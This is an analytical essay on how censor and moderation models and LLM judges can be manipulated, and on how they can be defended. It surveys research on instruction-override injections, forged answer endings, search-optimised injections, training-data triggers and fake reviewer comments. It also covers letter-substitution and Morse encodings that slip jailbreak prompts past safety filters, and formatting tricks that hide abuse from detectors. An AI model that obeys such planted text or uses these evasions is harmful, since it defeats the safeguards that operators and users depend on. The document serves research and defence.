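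*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 papers on the subject. It describes a judge as a function that takes one or more texts and a set of instructions, and returns a score, label, ranking or choice. A censor model is a judge that takes one text and a policy prompt, and returns a label such as ALLOW or BLOCK.

### How far a judge resembles a censor

Someone attacking a model judge is in nearly the same position as someone attacking a model used for censorship. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025, a different group from the Li and colleagues who tested AI reviewers) tested 15 attacks and 8 defences on model judges. They assumed that the attacker could write anything in the submitted text but could not change the judge's instructions or weights, and they named content moderation as one place where such attacks might happen.

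The verdicts differ more, since a judge typically gives a score out of ten and researchers may count any rise as a success, whereas a censored author needs the verdict reversed. A censor model also checks for violations, and its policy prompt may list manipulation as one, as the prompt by Palla and colleagues did. Success rates against judges are therefore probably higher than an author could achieve against a censor.

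A censor model also looks more vulnerable than many judges because it reads one post at a time, while those judges compare two answers and pick the better one. Al Masoud and colleagues report that short phrases found by automated search inflated scores much more reliably when the judge rated one text at a time than when it compared two.

Some weaknesses of model judges don't apply to censor models. For example, judges that check answers to set problems have accepted a single punctuation mark as correct in up to 80 or 90 percent of cases. Al Masoud and colleagues attribute this to the judge solving the problem itself instead of assessing the answer, and a censor model has no problem to solve.

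### Hand-written attacks

Li and colleagues first published their results in June 2025 and have since added newer models, including GPT-5. They had a small model write deliberately poor answers to eight kinds of task, including translation, news summaries, code, logic and mathematics. They then added attacks to these answers and gave them to 13 model judges.

Eight of the attacks needed no search. One was a plain instruction override. Another forged the end of the answer so that a new task seemed to follow, much as Beth Barnes did to the vetting model of 2022, and a third imitated the judge's own reasoning. The most effective attack combined several of these. On translation, it succeeded 94.6 percent of the time when the judge scored a single answer. When the judge had to choose between the poor translation and a good one, it failed to pick the good one 51 percent of the time.

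The 94.6 percent is less impressive than it looks. Li and colleagues did not want to credit an attack for improving the answer, so they subtracted any change in the text's quality, as measured by a separate program, from the change in the judge's score:

shift = (change in score ÷ 10) − (change in measured quality)

They counted an attempt as successful if the shift was above zero. Suppose a planted line lowers the measured quality of a translation by 0.05, but the judge still gives it 3 out of 10, as it did before. The shift is 0 − (−0.05) = 0.05, so the attempt counts as a success even though the judge's score did not change.

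The size of the shift is more informative than the success rate. Seven attacks on GPT-5 succeeded in 83 percent of attempts but shifted its score by an average of only 0.12, or just over one point out of ten. A change that small would get few posts past a censor. By contrast, a plain override against gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download, succeeded in 99.7 percent of attempts, with an average shift of 0.86, close to the largest possible. So a crude instruction can still almost completely control the score given by a large model that reasons before it answers. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes OpenAI's moderation model, gpt-oss-safeguard, as a further-trained version of gpt-oss. The extra training may have removed the weakness, but Li and colleagues did not test the moderation model.

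Attacks on the judges succeeded most often where quality is a matter of opinion. In the two-way comparisons, they succeeded 70 to 74 percent of the time on summaries of text and code, but only 28 to 31 percent of the time on logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. If the same holds for censor models, a vague rule against harming "the nation's image" would be easier to override than a ban on naming election candidates.

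PAI-Judge, a commercial judging service from Alibaba's cloud business, held up better. Its scores barely changed when Li and colleagues tried five hand-written attacks, and an automated search guided by the returned scores did not reliably raise them either. The scores swung widely only when the researchers also added long stretches of irrelevant text. On one version of the service, some lengths pushed the overall score down to about 1 out of 10. They tried this on a single answer, so the extent of the weakness is unknown. The method would be impractical for a public post, because readers would have to scroll past a page of padding.

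### Injections found by search

An optimised injection can work much better than a hand-written one if the attacker has a copy of the judge. The best-known example is JudgeDeceiver (Shi et al., 2024). The attacker starts with a line of arbitrary tokens in his own answer and invents some competing answers, because he can't see the real ones. A program then calculates which replacement tokens would make the judge more likely to choose the attacker's answer, swaps them in, and repeats. It also favours replacements that work wherever the answer appears in the list and that read like natural language, so that a filter for gibberish won't catch them.

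JudgeDeceiver succeeded in 89 to 99 percent of attempts against four open models, according to Al Masoud and colleagues, while the best hand-written attack succeeded in about 40 percent. Injections it found on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, also worked on models the attacker could not inspect, succeeding 88 percent of the time on Claude 3 Sonnet and 79 percent on GPT-4. Both models are now outdated, and their successors have had years of training against injections. But an author can still practise on a downloaded model in private and submit only the finished text.

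By contrast, Li and colleagues found that their hand-written combination beat all seven of their search methods, and that the methods that adjusted individual tokens on another model hardly transferred. The two results are compatible because JudgeDeceiver had direct access to its main targets and tailored each injection to them, whereas Li and colleagues gave each search a fixed budget and often ran it on a different model from the one under attack. Search therefore helps an attacker who has the censor's model or a closely related one, but an attacker who has neither may do as well by hand.

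Al Masoud and colleagues also summarise a 2025 comparison by Maloyan and Namiot that supports this. A search that developed new attacks from the most successful earlier ones succeeded 73.8 percent of the time against a small Gemma model from Google, the highest rate in the study. But a simple override did better on every model than a more elaborate attack that used many complex words. Averaged across all the attacks, the success rate was 50 to 68 percent against open models and 27 to 44 percent against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

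### Tests closer to moderation

Nobody seems to have published a test that plants instructions in political posts and measures how often a moderation model allows those posts. The nearest equivalent is phishing detection, where a language model labels messages as safe or unsafe, including ones that fraudsters write to imitate a bank or an employer. The fraudster wants the model to answer "safe", much as a censored author wants a moderation model to answer "allow".

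In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), a simple override in the email got that verdict in 12.3 percent of attempts on Grok 3, 4.2 percent on GPT-4o and 1.3 percent on Claude Sonnet 4. These rates are far below those for model judges, probably because the success measure is stricter and because a model checking for fraud is less likely to follow instructions in the email. They are the best available guide to how often a crude injection would work against a censor model, though all three models date from 2025 or earlier.

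More careful attackers do better. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) found that instructions hidden in web pages could mislead phishing detectors in controlled experiments, in existing systems and on real phishing sites. Like the résumé writers, the attackers benefited because the model read text that people could not see.

### The wording of the policy prompt

Li and colleagues compared three widely used sets of instructions for model judges. All three were clear and well organised, but they differed greatly in how well they resisted the same attack. The table shows how often two small models failed to prefer the good translation when the poor one contained a forged ending.

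| Instructions to the judge | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vanilla (short) | 37.5% | 6.7% |
| Arena-Hard | 96.3% | 0% |
| Google Vertex | 49.2% | 73.3% |

The instructions that fully protected Llama left Mistral almost defenceless, so no wording is safe in general. An operator has to test their own policy prompt on their own model, and retest when either changes.

The researchers then built a more robust prompt by changing one component at a time, such as the role, the criteria or the request for an explanation, and keeping the changes that made the attack succeed less often. The final prompt has the judge write its own translation first, look for errors, and explain itself before giving a preference. It cut the forged ending's success rate against Mistral from 96 to 14 percent. The combined attack, which the researchers had not used while building the prompt, still succeeded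 38 percent of the time.

Someone with access to the policy prompt can also weaken it on purpose. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a program made small edits to a judge's written criteria. The judge's accuracy on harmlessness questions fell by up to 27.9 percent, but it still did well on the standard test its operator would have used to check it. Independent evaluators rated the altered criteria as better written. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), email assistants given instructions chosen to make them fail missed phishing more than 97 percent of the time, compared with roughly 9 to 20 percent for people in simulations. The employee who changed Grok's prompt could have made such edits, but an outside author can't.

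### Markers, warnings and training

The simplest defences only add words to the prompt. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a typical example, a toxicity-detection prompt that tells the model to ignore any instructions inside the comment and answer with a single digit. The paper does not measure whether this wording helps.

Li and colleagues did measure such defences, on translation. Without any defence, about 60 percent of attacks succeeded by their lenient standard.

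| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Honest performance kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Markers around the submitted text | 61% | 93% |
| Instructions repeated after the text | 64% | 92% |
| Warning about manipulation | 62% | 93% |
| Fixed format with reserved markers | 60% | 84% |
| Second language model as detector | 27% | 67% |
| Filter for improbable wording, whole text | 28% | 43% |
| Filter for improbable wording, passage by passage | 22% | 40% |
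| Splitting words into unusual tokens | 17% | 30% |

For the detector and the two filters, the last column shows the share of honest texts that they let through. For the other defences, it shows how closely the judge's scores for honest texts matched the scores it gave without a defence.

The first three defences had no measurable effect. This seems to contradict Akdemir and Levy, who cut attacks on a résumé screener to 4 percent with markers and warnings. But they tested only OpenAI models and counted an attack only if it had a large effect. Markers and warnings probably do little unless the model is good at following its operator's instructions.

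Markers can at best stop the author from faking the end of his text. The fixed format in the table enforces this boundary more strictly, because software deletes the reserved markers from anything the author submits. The format lowered the attack success rate by about six percentage points, from a slightly higher starting rate. Neither defence removes role confusion, so the model can still follow an instruction inside the boundary if it sounds official.

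Developers can go further by training a model to rank instructions by source. They show it many examples in which low-ranked text contradicts the operator, and reward it for following the operator. The fixed format comes from a method called StruQ. The full method includes such training, but Li and colleagues tested only the formatting, so their figure does not cover trained models. Training should make a model less likely to obey the submitted text, however it is worded. But as Ye and colleagues described, models may memorise familiar attacks and still follow unfamiliar ones.

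### Detectors in front of the model

A detector is meant to remove the injection before the censor model reads it. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier, with 86 million parameters, that scores a text for signs of an injection or jailbreak. *RAISED* (2026) tested a set-up for software agents in which the main model received a short notice in place of any text that scored as unsafe.

That arrangement would be a mistake for a censor, because if the main model judged the notice instead of the post, it would find nothing objectionable and might allow the post. The operator has to decide separately what happens to flagged posts, and the natural choices are to block them or send them to a person. If the detector raises many false alarms, blocking would remove many acceptable posts, and human review would take a lot of staff time.

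*Semalith v1.4* (2026) reports that the detector Prompt Guard 2 wrongly flagged 96 percent of the harmless requests in one collection and 98 percent in another, because it treated anything edgy as an attack. The figures come from the maker of a rival classifier, so they may show Prompt Guard at its worst. But it might make the same mistake with political argument, which is often edgy and often urges people to ignore or reject something.

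The best defence in the table, if protection and accuracy count equally, was a second language model used to detect injections. Li and colleagues trace this detector to the vetting model that Armstrong and Gorman proposed in 2022. It stopped roughly half the attacks but rejected a third of honest texts, much as the original had wrongly rejected a request for birthday ideas. In *CourtGuard*, Wu and Maslowski (2025) tried to reduce such errors by having one model argue that a text was harmless, another argue that it was an injection, and a third decide. This produced fewer false positives than a single model but was generally worse at detecting injections.

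Filters for improbable wording can catch the odd strings that some search methods produce, but they fail when the search also selects for natural language. Al Masoud and colleagues report that three detectors missed between 40 and 100 percent of JudgeDeceiver's injections.

### Classifiers that only return a label

An operator can avoid the problem of injected instructions by using a label-only classifier, but an attacker can still look for text that it mislabels.

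Suppose a classifier gives each word a number, adds them up and flags any text with a total above 2.2. An insult counts for 2.0 and a harmless noun beside it for 0.4, because that noun appeared in many abusive comments in the training data. The total is 2.4, so the classifier flags the text. If the writer replaces the noun with a synonym that counts for 0.1, the total falls to 2.1 and the text passes with the insult intact. A real classifier combines words in far more complicated ways, but anyone who has a copy can calculate which changes would lower the score.

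Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, attacked Llama Guard 2, a version of Meta's classifier with eight billion weights. Their program calculated how small changes to the internal representation of each word would affect the verdict, then substituted the nearest real words. This changed the verdict on 1,609 of 2,000 statements about minority groups, or 80 percent. Some of the statements were toxic and others harmless, so some of these successes made the classifier flag harmless text. Even before the attack, the classifier was only 69 percent accurate on such statements.

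The attack was much weaker without access to Llama Guard 2. Furniturewala and Zubiaga took altered texts that had fooled four smaller classifiers and gave them to Llama Guard 2. Overall, the transfer was between 1.8 and 14.6 percent, which they describe as near zero, but those averages include harmless texts, which would not need disguising. On toxic texts alone, the transfer was 19 to 42 percent. The lowest figures come from rude comments on Wikipedia, few of which Llama Guard 2 recognised as unsafe even before they were altered. It had recognised more of the toxic statements about minorities, and 31 to 42 percent of those got through once altered. An author with no access to the classifier would therefore have a fair chance of getting past it, provided that his message survived the substitutions.

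Llama Guard 2 has 1,024 attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Furniturewala and Zubiaga partly repaired the model by switching off one head, which raised its accuracy on the altered texts from 3 to 41 percent. They did not test whether this reduced accuracy on ordinary texts, or whether an attacker could run the search again on the repaired model.

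Attackers can also compromise a classifier through its training data. In one study in the survey by Al Masoud and colleagues, attackers planted a hidden trigger during training and then got safety classifiers to pass toxic content as safe 84 percent of the time. A supplier of training data could do this, but the author of a post can't.

### Several models and a human reviewer

An attack tailored to one model may fail on another, so an operator can use several models together. Maloyan and Namiot found that committees of seven different models cut the success rate of attacks to between 10 and 19 percent, better than any single defence they tried. The gain was limited because the models shared weaknesses. An attack that worked on one open model also worked on another 50 to 63 percent of the time.

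The operator could also block a post whenever any of the seven models flags it. An author would then have to fool all seven, but the committee would block more honest posts. If each model wrongly flags 2 percent of honest posts, independently of the others, the committee wrongly flags 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13 percent. The committee also costs seven times as much to run as a single model.

A human reviewer will usually spot an injection, but how much this helps depends on how the system uses the reviewer's opinion. In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a workflow in which a model labels a post as hateful or normal, a reviewer comments, and the model decides again. They left the posts unchanged and wrote fake reviewer comments that always argued for the wrong label.

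On one collection of posts, the strongest comments reduced accuracy from 84 to 63 percent for GPT-5.1, from 85 to 44 percent for Gemini 2.5, and from 76 to 22 percent for a small Qwen model. It was easier to get most of the models to flag an innocent post than to accept a hateful one. A neutral request to reconsider did not restore GPT-5.1's original judgement. Warning the models or asking them to reason first reduced the effect but did not remove it.

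The reviewer's decision should replace the model's verdict, not serve as advice to the model. Users' complaints and authors' appeals carry the same risk if the model reads them, because Lu and colleagues found that a plausible argument often changed a verdict even when it contained no command.

### Fifty tries or three

None of these defences reliably reduces the success rate to zero, so it matters how often an author can try. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a success rate of 2 percent, an author has a 64 percent chance of getting through at least once in 50 attempts, but a 6 percent chance if the platform bans him after three.

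The other rows of the table apply the same formula to the rates for phishing emails.

| Success rate per attempt | Three tries | 50 tries | Tries needed for an even chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 4% | 48% | 53 |
| 2% | 6% | 64% | 35 |
| 4.2% (GPT-4o) | 12% | 88% | 17 |
| 12.3% (Grok 3) | 33% | 99.9% | 6 |

Banning an author after three tries protects the operator about as well as a large improvement in the model. An author with three tries against Grok 3 is less likely to succeed than one with 50 tries against Claude Sonnet 4.

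Real attempts are not independent. A success rate of 2 percent measured over many different texts may mean that the injection always works on 2 percent of them and never on the rest. Submitting the same post 50 times would then gain nothing. An author who learns from each verdict will do better than the formula predicts, and an attacker who practises on a downloaded copy of the model needs hardly any attempts on the platform itself.

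The limit also protects the operator less well against a crowd. If 10,000 people each make three attempts, each with a 2 percent chance of success, about 590 of them will succeed. If they share what worked, the rest will soon succeed too, at least until the operator notices.

### The censor's toolkit

Anything that makes a censor model harder to fool serves whoever writes the policy. In *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) warn that this problem applies to alignment in general, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. They argue that alignment methods enforce whatever values someone supplies, and that governments and the companies that build the models can supply those values. Some already use this power for political ends. Improving the methods therefore also makes it easier to control information. Ball and Hackemann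 explicitly include safety classifiers, since making them more accurate also makes censorship more effective.

Their main concern is what chatbots tell people, but the argument applies at least as well to models that screen posts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier released in September 2025, has nine categories of unsafe content. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* lists "Politically Sensitive Topics" among them, alongside violence, self-harm and jailbreaks. Training the classifier to resist fraudsters will presumably also make it better at resisting dissidents. An operator could write the same category into a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard.

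Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue. They point to suicides linked to chatbots, to criminals who would use unprotected models, and to the greater harm that more autonomous systems could do. They reserve the word "misuse" for control that violates internationally recognised human rights or serves a few powerful people against the interests of users.

Ball and Hackemann also describe two opposing views. One is that alignment should stop, and that jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance", like the VPNs people use to get around internet blocks. The other is that the danger is exaggerated, because governments can censor AI by banning foreign models, and because courts and laws in democracies restrain abuse. They reply that many countries have no such laws, and that in the United States the constitution might even protect a company that manipulated its own model.

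The case for making moderation models robust is stronger for prompt injection than for alignment in general, because the same injection can help a dissident or a fraudster. Robustness also protects speech, since a government's supporters could use the weakness that Lu and colleagues found to make a model condemn innocent posts by the government's critics.

Hardening a model also seems to help an open platform more than a police state. Suppose better training cuts each injection's success rate from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. On a platform where anyone can open new accounts and try 50 times, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once falls from 64 percent to about 10 percent. Where accounts carry real names and the third violation ends in a ban, it falls from 6 percent to 0.6 percent. The state gains little from a better model because it had already prevented most injections by limiting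 attempts and frightening people.

A model that resists manipulation may still help a government in another way, by making it easier to do without people who check the model's verdicts. A government that could not trust the model would have to keep paying those people, some of whom might be slow, lenient or sympathetic.

Ball and Hackemann propose public standards for testing what a model suppresses, access for independent auditors, and enough competing models that users can leave a censored one. These would help someone choosing a chatbot, but users can't choose the model that a platform or state uses to censor their posts. Ball and Hackemann concede that nobody in the debate has yet found an answer for cases where the state itself is the malicious actor.

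## Disguising the message instead of commanding the censor

An author can also get past a censor model without giving it instructions, by disguising the message so that people can interpret it but the model can't. An injection, by contrast, works only if the model interprets the planted sentence and follows it. Training a model to ignore instructions in a post therefore doesn't help it recognise a pun. Disguise can also defeat keyword lists and label-only classifiers, which don't follow instructions in the text.

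Several researchers have argued that no filter can catch every disguised message. Their proofs concern chatbots, whose users can take their time decoding an answer. Someone writing for the public must be understood by strangers, and most of the methods in the proofs are useless for that.

### A censor as a rule for replacing strings

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, start from a definition that covers keyword lists, classifiers and language models alike. Take every string that anyone could build from a given set of tokens. The operator's rules permit some of these strings, and P is the set of permitted ones. A censorship mechanism is a function *f* that turns any string *x* into a permitted string:

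f(x) = x if x is in P; otherwise f(x) = x′, where x′ is also in P

On the town website, *f* would leave a notice about the lantern parade unchanged and replace a plea to vote for Ana Ruiz with a line such as "This notice is unavailable".

*Syntactic* rules, such as a ban on a list of slurs, concern the form of the text. *Semantic* rules concern its meaning, as most rules in a policy prompt do. A computer can easily check a syntactic rule, but Glukhov and colleagues argue that it can't reliably check a semantic one.

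Glukhov and colleagues first consider texts that are computer programs. Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether a program will ever print a forbidden slogan. One could then take any program, suppress its output, and add a last line that prints the slogan. The new program would print the slogan only if the original finishes, so the checker could tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. Glukhov and colleagues rely on Rice's theorem, which extends the result to practically any question about what a program does.

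In *Position*, a revised version of the paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) conclude that no algorithm can universally decide from a text's meaning whether it is permissible. That goes further than the proof, because a post about a mayor, unlike a program, doesn't have to be run to find out what it means. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to texts of limited length on computers with limited memory. The theorem matters more for a filter that looks for malicious software.

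### Codes that the filter can't read

The argument about codes does cover texts of limited length. It assumes that an encoded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the reader can decode it, and that the chatbot follows instructions well enough to encode its answer in any way the user asks. In the 2023 paper's illustration, the input is a slogan from George Orwell's *Animal Farm*, "all animals are equal", with each letter moved three places along the alphabet. The model decodes it and returns the end of the slogan in another simple code. A filter that can't decode either string won't detect the slogan.

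For any forbidden sentence and any permitted one, somebody could invent a code that turns the first into the second. "The parade starts at six" might be the coded form of "Vote for Ana Ruiz". The filter has no information about which codes the reader knows, so it can't rule out a forbidden meaning for any string. If it must block every string that could carry such a meaning, it has to block all of them, and the only alternative is to permit all of them.

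This conclusion depends on a demanding standard, under which the parade notice counts as forbidden because some reader might have a key. A government that wants to suppress most criticism does not need to meet that standard. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that they consider worst cases and that AI developers may settle for tests instead of proofs. Their theorem also applies only to a model's output. For input, they rely instead on the argument about programs.

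### Permitted pieces of a forbidden whole

A user can also ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them himself, which Glukhov and colleagues call a *mosaic prompt*. Their examples are malicious programs whose individual functions look harmless. They write the forbidden text as w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ), where each *e* is a permitted piece and S is the structure that joins them. The censor can check every piece but not S, because only the user knows it.

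In the extreme case, an operator allows a chatbot to give only two answers, and the user asks for a forbidden text one bit at a time. An author might extract a policy prompt from a censor's verdicts in the same way. The method fails if a filter blocks the requests. The answers must also give the user information they don't already have. For example, a chatbot may be allowed to output every letter of the alphabet, but a user would already have to know the text to put the letters in the right order.

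People who post publicly can split a message in the same way. One notice on the town website might say that the bridge is still shut, another that Ana Ruiz repairs bridges, and a third that the election is on Sunday. A censor model that reads one notice at a time finds no endorsement, but a resident who sees only one will miss it too. The operator can have the model read all of an author's recent notices together, although the pieces could then come from different accounts.

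### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A filter has to run quickly and use little compute, so companies usually make it much smaller than the model it protects. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can exploit this difference in size.

Their proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, which locks a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computation. In the standard version, the solver squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number *n*, and repeats this *t* times. With *n* = 55, a starting number of 2 and ten squarings, the remainders are 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16. The last remainder, 16, is the solution.

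The puzzle's maker has a shortcut because he knows that 55 is 5 × 11. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. He can replace 1,024 with 24, its remainder after division by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40, and 2²⁴ also leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 55. In a real puzzle, *n* is so large that nobody else can find its factors, so the solver has to do every squaring in turn.

The attacker encrypts a forbidden request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. A language model normally uses random digits to choose among possible next words, so the attacker can have a model use these digits instead to write an innocent-looking request, perhaps for a poem. The chatbot that receives it works out the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle and carries out the hidden request. A filter without time to solve the puzzle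 can't tell this request from an innocent one.

The proof assumes that the filter has much less computing time than the chatbot, and that nobody can speed up the squarings, even by using many computers at once. Innocent requests must vary enough to leave room for the hidden digits. The filter must also let innocent requests through, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything.

The theorem's most important assumption is that somebody built the chatbot to look for such puzzles. *Lecture 18* (2026), Marinov and Fitzgerald's notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, makes clear that the theorem doesn't mean every deployed model is open to attack. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) omits this assumption when it reports that the result should hold for any alignment system based on filters.

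Ball and colleagues also prove that a filter on a chatbot's answers can fail even if it has more computing power than the chatbot. In that proof, however, the harm appears only when something with far more time than the filter or the chatbot solves the puzzle.

Much simpler codes can get past real filters. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment from October 2025 in which Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues replaced each letter of a forbidden request with another letter and told the chatbot how to decode it. The filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok let the requests through, and the models decoded and answered them.

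In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) tried several codes on two small filters, Meta's Llama Guard 2 and Google's ShieldGemma. The table shows the share of 1,097 jailbreak prompts that each filter let through.

| Code | Llama Guard 2 | ShieldGemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34% | 79% |
| ASCII | 66% | 78% |
| Unicode | 78% | 88% |
| Morse | 81% | 87% |
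| Letter substitution | 81% | 92% |
| Letters shifted by three | 88% | 92% |

ShieldGemma missed most of the prompts even in plain English, so encoding them could add few further misses. The figures also don't show how often a chatbot would have decoded and answered the prompts. Ball and colleagues give only two examples of this, both with Gemini 2.5 Flash. An operator could stop all these codes without decoding them by blocking any text that the filter can't read.

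### A public post needs readers

The user of a chatbot chooses the code, knows the key and has a capable model to decode the message. The author of a public post has to reach strangers who have no key and little patience. Publishing the key also gives it to the censor, and an author who shares it only with friends could have sent them the message privately.

The cryptographic result is even less useful to someone hiding a message from a censor. It requires the receiver to have more computing power than the filter, but a person reading on a phone has far less than the platform. If a time-lock puzzle takes too much computation for the censor to solve, almost no reader could solve it either.

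A small loss of readers at each step can also stop a post from spreading. Suppose everyone who understands a post shows it to five more people. If nine in ten readers understand it, each reader brings in 4.5 more on average, and the audience grows quickly. If only one in ten understands it, each reader brings in 0.5 on average. A thousand initial readers then lead to 500 new readers in the next round and about 63 three rounds after that.

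A disguise for the public therefore has to rely on something that people do easily and the censor's software does badly.

### Text that people see and models miss

A person notices at once which words on a page are bold or highlighted, while most moderation software processes a plain sequence of tokens. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, hid short abusive phrases, mostly ten words or fewer, inside favourable reviews of hotels, films and similar things. They made the words of each phrase stand out so that a reader could pick them out from the harmless text.

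The researchers tried 108 combinations of layout, style and ways of splitting the phrase. In the first round, 120 people compared pairs of texts and chose the one where the abuse was easier to recognise. Each style's score is the share of comparisons in which people chose it or called the two texts equally easy. Averaged over all layouts, bold and highlighting scored 0.70, colour 0.64, special Unicode letters 0.63 and irregular capitals 0.44. Masking some of the letters scored only 0.22, because it hid the phrase from people too.

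In the second round, 250 people read single texts on their phones and typed out any harmful words they found. The best combination used whole highlighted words at irregular points in the review, and 92 percent of participants recognised the phrase. Yang and colleagues then ran automated detectors on texts in this form. The ranges in the table cover five kinds of content: hate, violence, sex, self-harm and insults.

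| Detector | Plain phrases caught | Disguised phrases caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 45–75% | 0% |
| Enkrypt AI | 65–97% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 75–98% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75–100% | 0–1% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 78–97% | 0–3% |
| GPT-4o | 89–100% | 2–4% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 78–97% | 0–5% |
| Perspective API | 62–94% | 1–6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 92–100% | 7–12% |
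| Azure AI Content Safety | 61–89% | 12–17% |

When the researchers allowed three attempts with different layouts, up to 100 percent of the texts evaded detection, and at least 86 percent of people could still recognise the phrase. Without highlighting, which Reddit, for example, doesn't offer, the recognition rate was at least 84 percent.

Older tricks with spelling and word choice did much worse. Three standard methods got only 8 to 10 percent of texts past GPT-4o, which missed up to 11 percent of some kinds of phrases even when they were undisguised. Small spelling changes eventually defeated the filters on Chinese chatbots, but they work poorly against a language model.

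The participants in the study knew that they were looking for harmful language, so ordinary readers would probably miss more. In a check with harmless texts, they wrongly reported abuse only about 3 percent of the time. An insult is easier to recognise from a few words than a political argument is, so the method would suit a slogan or the time of a protest, but not an essay. All the texts were in English. The detectors include models as old as GPT-4o, so the rates may not hold for current models.

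The disguise is weak against a censor that can also see the page. Many current models accept images, so the operator could give the model a picture of the post as readers see it. Yang and colleagues favour moderation that takes visual cues into account and doubt that new examples or a reworded prompt would be enough. A human moderator would easily notice an insult highlighted in a hotel review.

### Homophones and allusions in Chinese

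Chinese writers can disguise a word by replacing it with one that sounds similar. Mandarin has only about 400 syllables, not counting tones, for thousands of characters, so many words sound alike. The best-known political example comes from the official slogan of a "harmonious society". Internet users began using "harmonise" sarcastically to mean "censor", then replaced it with "river crab", which sounds almost the same. Readers can recognise the original word by its sound, but a filter that checks for forbidden characters will miss it. An operator can convert the characters to their sounds and compare those, but such a filter might also block harmless text about seafood.

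An allusion, such as "May 35th" for June 4, uses ordinary words, and strangers can understand it without agreeing on a key in advance because they already know of the same event. It resembles a mosaic prompt whose structure is in the readers' memories. But the censor's staff know of the event too, which is why four of the Chinese chatbots blocked the question about "May 35th".

Language models probably recognise famous puns and allusions better than new ones, since their training data contains explanations of the famous ones, as GPT-4's probably did for Chernyshevsky's novel. For a new pun, the model has only the context. Neither the weakness with coded speech that Ryan and colleagues reported in 2025 nor the tests of chatbot filters show how well a current model reads a new Chinese pun.

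Even a model that knows the code may not be able to tell whether an author is using it. Shumailov (2023), in *A Machine Learning Challenge or a Computer Security Problem?*, suggests that harmfulness may depend more on how someone intends to use information than on the information itself. Similarly, the same sentence about river crabs may be a complaint about censorship or a plan for dinner.

### The censor's reply

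An operator can undo many disguises before the model reads the text. Software can replace special Unicode letters with ordinary ones, correct common misspellings and remove formatting. If the platform also publishes this *normalised* version, the bold words that carried the message look like all the others, so readers can no longer pick it out.

Normalising can't reveal what "river crab" means, so the operator has to learn about each new code word. Adding it to a keyword list also blocks innocent uses, and retraining a classifier to separate the two uses takes more work. With a language model, he can add one line to the policy prompt to explain the second meaning and allow posts about food. Code words made of common words used to be the hardest kind to ban, and a language model makes them easier to block.

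Chinese chatbot companies are supposed to update their keyword lists every week, and the US standards agency, NIST, recommends a similar routine for protecting AI systems. Its *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* (2026) presents a proof by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The proof doesn't include a method for finding the prompts that work. Vassilev therefore advises operators to keep searching for weaknesses, correct them quickly and limit the damage, until finding a new attack takes more resources than attackers have. A censor can follow the same advice by banning each code word before it reaches many people, even if no filter recognises them all.

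### How long a code word lasts

A code word is useful to the public only once many strangers understand it, and by then the censor can easily find someone to explain it. How many people learn the word before it is blocked depends heavily on how fast the censor reacts. Suppose 100 people know a new word and the number doubles every day. After a week, 12,800 people know it. If the censor notices the word then and blocks it the next day, 25,600 people have learned it. If he instead waits another week for the regular update, more than 1.6 million have.

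A disguise that lasts a few days may be enough to announce a protest or spread news of a scandal. A long campaign needs one new word after another, and each change loses some of the people who had learned the last one. Visual disguises may last longer against software that reads only plain text, because the operator has to change how the system reads posts rather than add a word to a list. But once the operator makes that change, it works against every slogan disguised in the same style.

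Old posts remain at risk after the code word stops working, because the operator can search the archive for it. A person who wrote about river crabs can claim to have meant the food, though this helps only if the authorities feel they need proof. Someone who planted a sentence telling the censor model to approve the post lacks that excuse, because the sentence has no innocent meaning.
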